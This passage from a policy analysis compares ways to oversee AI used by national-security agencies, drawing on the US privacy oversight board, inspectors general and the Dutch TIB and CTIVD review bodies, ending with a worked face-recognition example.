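The closest American model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2007 to review counterterrorism programmes. The Senate confirms its five members for six-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. According to Patel and Toomey's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in Just Security, the board can read classified documents, question officials at any federal agency, and subpoena companies through the attorney general. It can recommend that an agency stop a programme but can't order the agency to do so.

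The board's best work concerned the bulk collection of Americans' call records and Section 702, a law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. It told the public how these programmes operated and used the agencies' own files to judge whether they worked. But one of its members criticised it for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, another National Security Agency programme. The board also had only 25 staff at the end of 2023, just one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

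In January 2025 the Trump administration asked two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign, then dismissed them without giving a reason. That left the board with one member and no quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. He reasoned that if members could be removed freely, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

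The ruling has had no practical effect so far. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended it that July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October the court paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The president won the trade commission case in June 2026, according to *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026). The privacy board's case was still undecided in mid-November, when James urged the judges to side with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). The members can argue that their board only investigates and advises, whereas the trade commission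 enforces the law, but the Supreme Court's decision has made their case harder.

Inspectors general work inside agencies, where they audit programmes and investigate misconduct. More than 70 exist by statute, and the president appoints 36 with the Senate's consent, according to CBPP (2025), a policy research centre. An agency must give a formal decision on each audit finding, but inspectors general can't order it to change a system. They have still exposed poor evaluation of security technology, including the Pentagon's augmented-reality headset and Homeland Security's social media pilots.

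Congress tried to protect inspectors general in 2022 by requiring the president to give 30 days' notice before dismissing one, along with "detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by Law & Crime. Days into his second term, Trump dismissed a group of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving notice or reasons. A judge ruled that this broke the law but did not reinstate the eight who sued, because they had not shown irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

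*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) links several of the removals to reports that criticised the administration and questions the independence of most of the replacements. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that opposes much of what the administration does, but official figures also show a decline in the inspectors general's work. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 per cent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal 2026, these offices issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. These figures don't measure the quality of the reports or show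 how many audits of AI were lost.

Patel and Toomey made their proposals before any of this. In a 2023 article for Just Security, they argued that security agencies should follow the same baseline rules as everyone else, with narrow and public modifications where a specific security need justified them. In 2024 they proposed an oversight authority for all AI in national security systems, either a larger version of the privacy board or a new body. Its members would work full-time, and some would be computer scientists. The authority would examine a system from the first decision to use it, and would have access to training data, tests and the models themselves. Each agency would name a senior official to notify the authority of every existing or planned system, so it wouldn't have to discover them for itself. The authority would also have to seek declassification of its reports.

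These proposals would fix most of the old board's weaknesses, but the new authority would still belong to the executive branch, and the president could probably dismiss its members, which is what disabled the old board. The authority could also only recommend that an agency stop using a system, not order it to. Congress could instead place the reviewers in the legislative branch, where its audit body, the Government Accountability Office, sits. That would protect them from the president, though the Constitution would probably prevent them from giving agencies orders.

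### Approval and later review in the Netherlands

When the Dutch civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD) wants to use an intrusive power such as hacking, a minister must first agree. A three-member committee called TIB then makes a binding decision on whether the minister's approval was lawful, and the service can't begin before that decision. Two members have broad experience in the judiciary and the third has technical expertise. The committee checks whether the measure is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, whether a milder one would do, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements.

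TIB ruled 206 of 4,615 requests (4.5 per cent) unlawful in 2025, according to its report for that year. British judges refused nine of about 6,100 interception and hacking warrants in 2024. The higher Dutch rate could mean stricter scrutiny or worse applications, and there is evidence for both. TIB attributes over a quarter of its refusals of AIVD requests to carelessness, such as missing information. But it also objected in principle to many plans to spy on people who posed no threat themselves but might lead to someone who did. The services got approval for nearly 70 per cent of the refused requests after amending them, for instance by choosing fewer targets. The other 60 or so were never approved.

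In an urgent case the minister can approve the measure orally, and the service must send TIB a written request without delay. If TIB then finds the approval unlawful, the service must destroy everything it has collected. TIB treats a case as urgent only if the service has to act within seven days of learning of the need. Urgent requests fell from 5.7 per cent of the total in 2023 to 2.9 per cent in 2025, after TIB pressed the services to submit them faster. In four cases in 2025, TIB found that a service had no good reason to use the urgent procedure, but it attached no consequences to this.

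The second body, CTIVD, checks what the services do during and after an operation. Most of its findings are advisory. Since July 2024, however, a temporary law on countries with offensive cyber programmes has replaced some of TIB's prior approval with binding supervision by CTIVD. Ministers wanted oversight to suit the pace of an operation, according to a letter to the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer. The same argument applies to AI, because a supplier may change a model several times after approval.

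CTIVD's 2026 investigation of bulk datasets held by the Dutch secret services is the best evidence of what later review can find. These datasets mostly concern people whom the services are not investigating. Bits of Freedom reports in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes* (2026) that too many employees had access to too much data and that the services kept data too long. The digital-rights group campaigns for stricter oversight, but ministers accepted most of CTIVD's recommendations in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

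The services had also exempted some large datasets from the safeguards on their own initiative, because technical departments used the data only to support other work, not to investigate anyone. CTIVD found no legal basis for this exemption, and ministers agreed. The ministers said they would address it in a planned new law and discuss with CTIVD what to do until then, but they did not promise to end it at once. Because this part of CTIVD's review was advisory, the exemption could continue.

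Binding decisions have had quicker results. In 2020, CTIVD reported that the services were unlawfully keeping data on millions of people. Bits of Freedom later won a complaint that forced the services to delete the data immediately, as it recounts in *The intelligence services want more power* (2026).

Deletion is harder once analysts have used the data. CTIVD recommended better ways to trace each piece of information from its source to the intelligence reports that rely on it. Ministers agreed to look into this but warned that it would be complex and need a lot of storage. An agency that can't trace a false match can delete the match itself but may miss the reports, watchlists and requests to allies that came from it.

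### Secret registers and reports to legislators

Reviewers can use a register to see which systems exist. President Biden's 2024 memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact national-security AI every year, but not to publish the lists. Patel suggested that agencies could release unclassified summaries, as Homeland Security and the FBI already do for some other systems. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, so whether agencies keep making the lists depends on the policy that replaces it.

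A register doesn't help reviewers find uses that are missing from it. CTIVD recommended preventing the services from overlooking bulk datasets, for example because nobody had reported them. Patel and Toomey's proposal has the same weakness, since the official who notifies the authority would work for the agency.

Legislators can review some classified material that the public can't see. Members of the CIVD, a committee of the Dutch lower house, may read the classified annex on strategic operations in TIB's report for 2025. The CIVD's *Report by the Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services* (2025) describes the committee's task as scrutinizing the classified side of government policy on the two services. The committee can question ministers about the annex, but it doesn't approve individual operations.

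Deeks wants American agencies to report to Congress on AI much as they report on covert action or offensive cyber operations. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that these models suit AI. A covert operation is a single event that an official can describe in a notice, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs matter, and its members and staff may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. Congress would probably find it easier to use mandatory reports on each new high-impact system, its measured error rate and any serious failure than notices about individual decisions.

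Secret reports can also lead to public ones. Congress requires the government to consider declassifying important rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret. The published opinions, though partly redacted, have shown the public how some programmes operate and whether agencies obeyed the court. Patel takes this as a sign that agencies could publish more about AI than they usually admit.

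### Expiry unless someone makes a fresh finding

A Dutch permission normally lasts three months. The service can ask for an extension, but TIB must again find the operation lawful. Some operations have been resubmitted every three months for years, so the time limit doesn't guarantee that an operation will end. However, the MIVD requests that TIB permanently refused were more often extensions of traditional intelligence work than new operations, which suggests that renewal is more than a formality. By contrast, the cancelled 2024 American framework let officials renew waivers that benefited their own agency.

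A legislature can also set an expiry date, but then unrelated politics can decide the outcome. Section 702 needed an extension in June 2026. Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director made a deal harder, according to *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two weeks later, *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the appointment had derailed a vote. Senators used the leverage the deadline gave them over the president in a dispute about the appointment, not about how well the surveillance worked. For a single AI system, a short-term permission that an expert body renews is likely to produce a better finding.

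### Tests whose results stay secret

These reviewers cannot judge a system's accuracy if nobody has measured it. A law could require an agency to test every exempt system and give the results to a reviewer with a security clearance, even if the public never sees them. The White House's June 2026 memorandum calls for standard test methods at classified levels, but the president can cancel the memorandum.

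Reviewers can also demand technical evidence before they approve a request. In 2025 TIB refused a hacking request because the MIVD had left out technical risks that TIB already knew about. TIB held that without this information, neither it nor the minister could judge whether the operation was proportionate. Patel suggests that Congress could require applications to the American surveillance court to disclose the data behind an AI system and its error rates. The court could also examine AI when it periodically reviews the rules of the Section 702 programme, which covered nearly 300,000 targets in 2024 without individual court orders.

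A secret test doesn't protect anyone if the agency can ignore a bad result. The tester needs either the power to stop the system or a duty to report the result to someone who has that power.

### Leaks and delay

Adding reviewers increases the risk of leaks, and a register of all exempt systems and their known faults would be valuable to foreign spies. But a review body can be small. TIB has three members, and the American board had 25 staff for the whole of counterterrorism. Leaks also come from inside government. According to questions from senators in the Eerste Kamer, CTIVD reported in November 2025 on an employee of the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator whom investigators suspected of passing state secrets to a foreign intelligence service. Excluding outsiders therefore doesn't remove the risk, though one case isn't enough to tell whether insiders or outsiders leak more.

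Protecting secrets can weaken review. Ministers told the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that CTIVD needs offices about as secure as those of the services and that ordinary buildings rarely qualify. Because of problems with its premises, CTIVD could not fully supervise the temporary law during an official evaluation of that law, according to a document of the Eerste Kamer. Supervision was complete only in 2025, according to CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025*. A government that replaces prior approval with later review should therefore check that the reviewer is ready.

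The objection about delay is weaker for planned uses. TIB handles about 96 per cent of requests within a week of the minister's approval, and urgent operations can start before it rules. Appeals take longer. The temporary law lets ministers appeal TIB's decisions to the country's highest administrative court, and in 2025 the defence minister won the only appeal TIB reports because TIB had misunderstood the facts. TIB complains that it now has to write much longer decisions, which has slowed some operations. But the successful appeal shows that reviewers make mistakes, so a way to correct them seems worth the time.

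A week's delay for review could matter to a drone unit whose software changes every few days. A reviewer could approve the type of use once and require a short test of each update. The unit would then need to apply again only if the targets or surroundings changed.

### The six designs and one face-recognition system

| Design | System goes untested | Agency alone decides it is exempt | Exemption never ends | Errors stay on file | Lessons stay secret |
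|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers with clearance | Can ask for tests | Can object | Can object | Can recommend deletion | Can publish findings |
| Approval by someone else | Can refuse without test results | Prevented if every use needs approval | Only if approval expires | Not addressed | Can publish totals |
| Secret register and reports | Shows which tests are missing | Reveals the decision | Shows how long it has lasted | Not addressed | Legislators can learn them |
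| Expiry | Only if renewal requires a test | Not addressed | Prevented if an outsider decides | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Secret mandatory tests | Prevented | Not addressed | Not addressed | Shows how common errors are | Testers can share general findings |
| Later review with binding powers | Can stop the system | Can overrule the agency | Can end the use | Can order deletion if records trace them | Can publish findings |

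In the earlier example, an intelligence service looks for foreign agents through street cameras, a use the EU AI Act leaves to national law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras record 100,000 faces a day and the seller's tests show one false match per 100,000 faces. The service would expect about one false match a day. If the true rate on dark, wet streets is five times higher, the system would wrongly flag about 450 people over 90 days instead of 90.

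A committee that approved the search in advance would probably rely on the seller's figure and miss the problem. A mandatory test on the service's own cameras would reveal it. The committee could then approve the search for only three months and require an analyst to check every match before anyone acts on it. To renew the approval, the service would have to report how many matches were correct. A later reviewer with binding powers could order the service to delete the false matches, and could find the files that relied on them if the service had kept proper records.

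The register matters less for this search because the committee already knows about the search. The register would help if the service started using the same software on airport cameras and decided that this needed no new approval. Outside reviewers who can only advise would add the least in this case, though they could publish a warning about wet streets, which a police force with the same system could use.

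People the system wrongly flagged would still not find out. Patel and Toomey stress that an oversight body is no substitute for notice and a remedy. In this case, though, notice might have to wait until the search ended.
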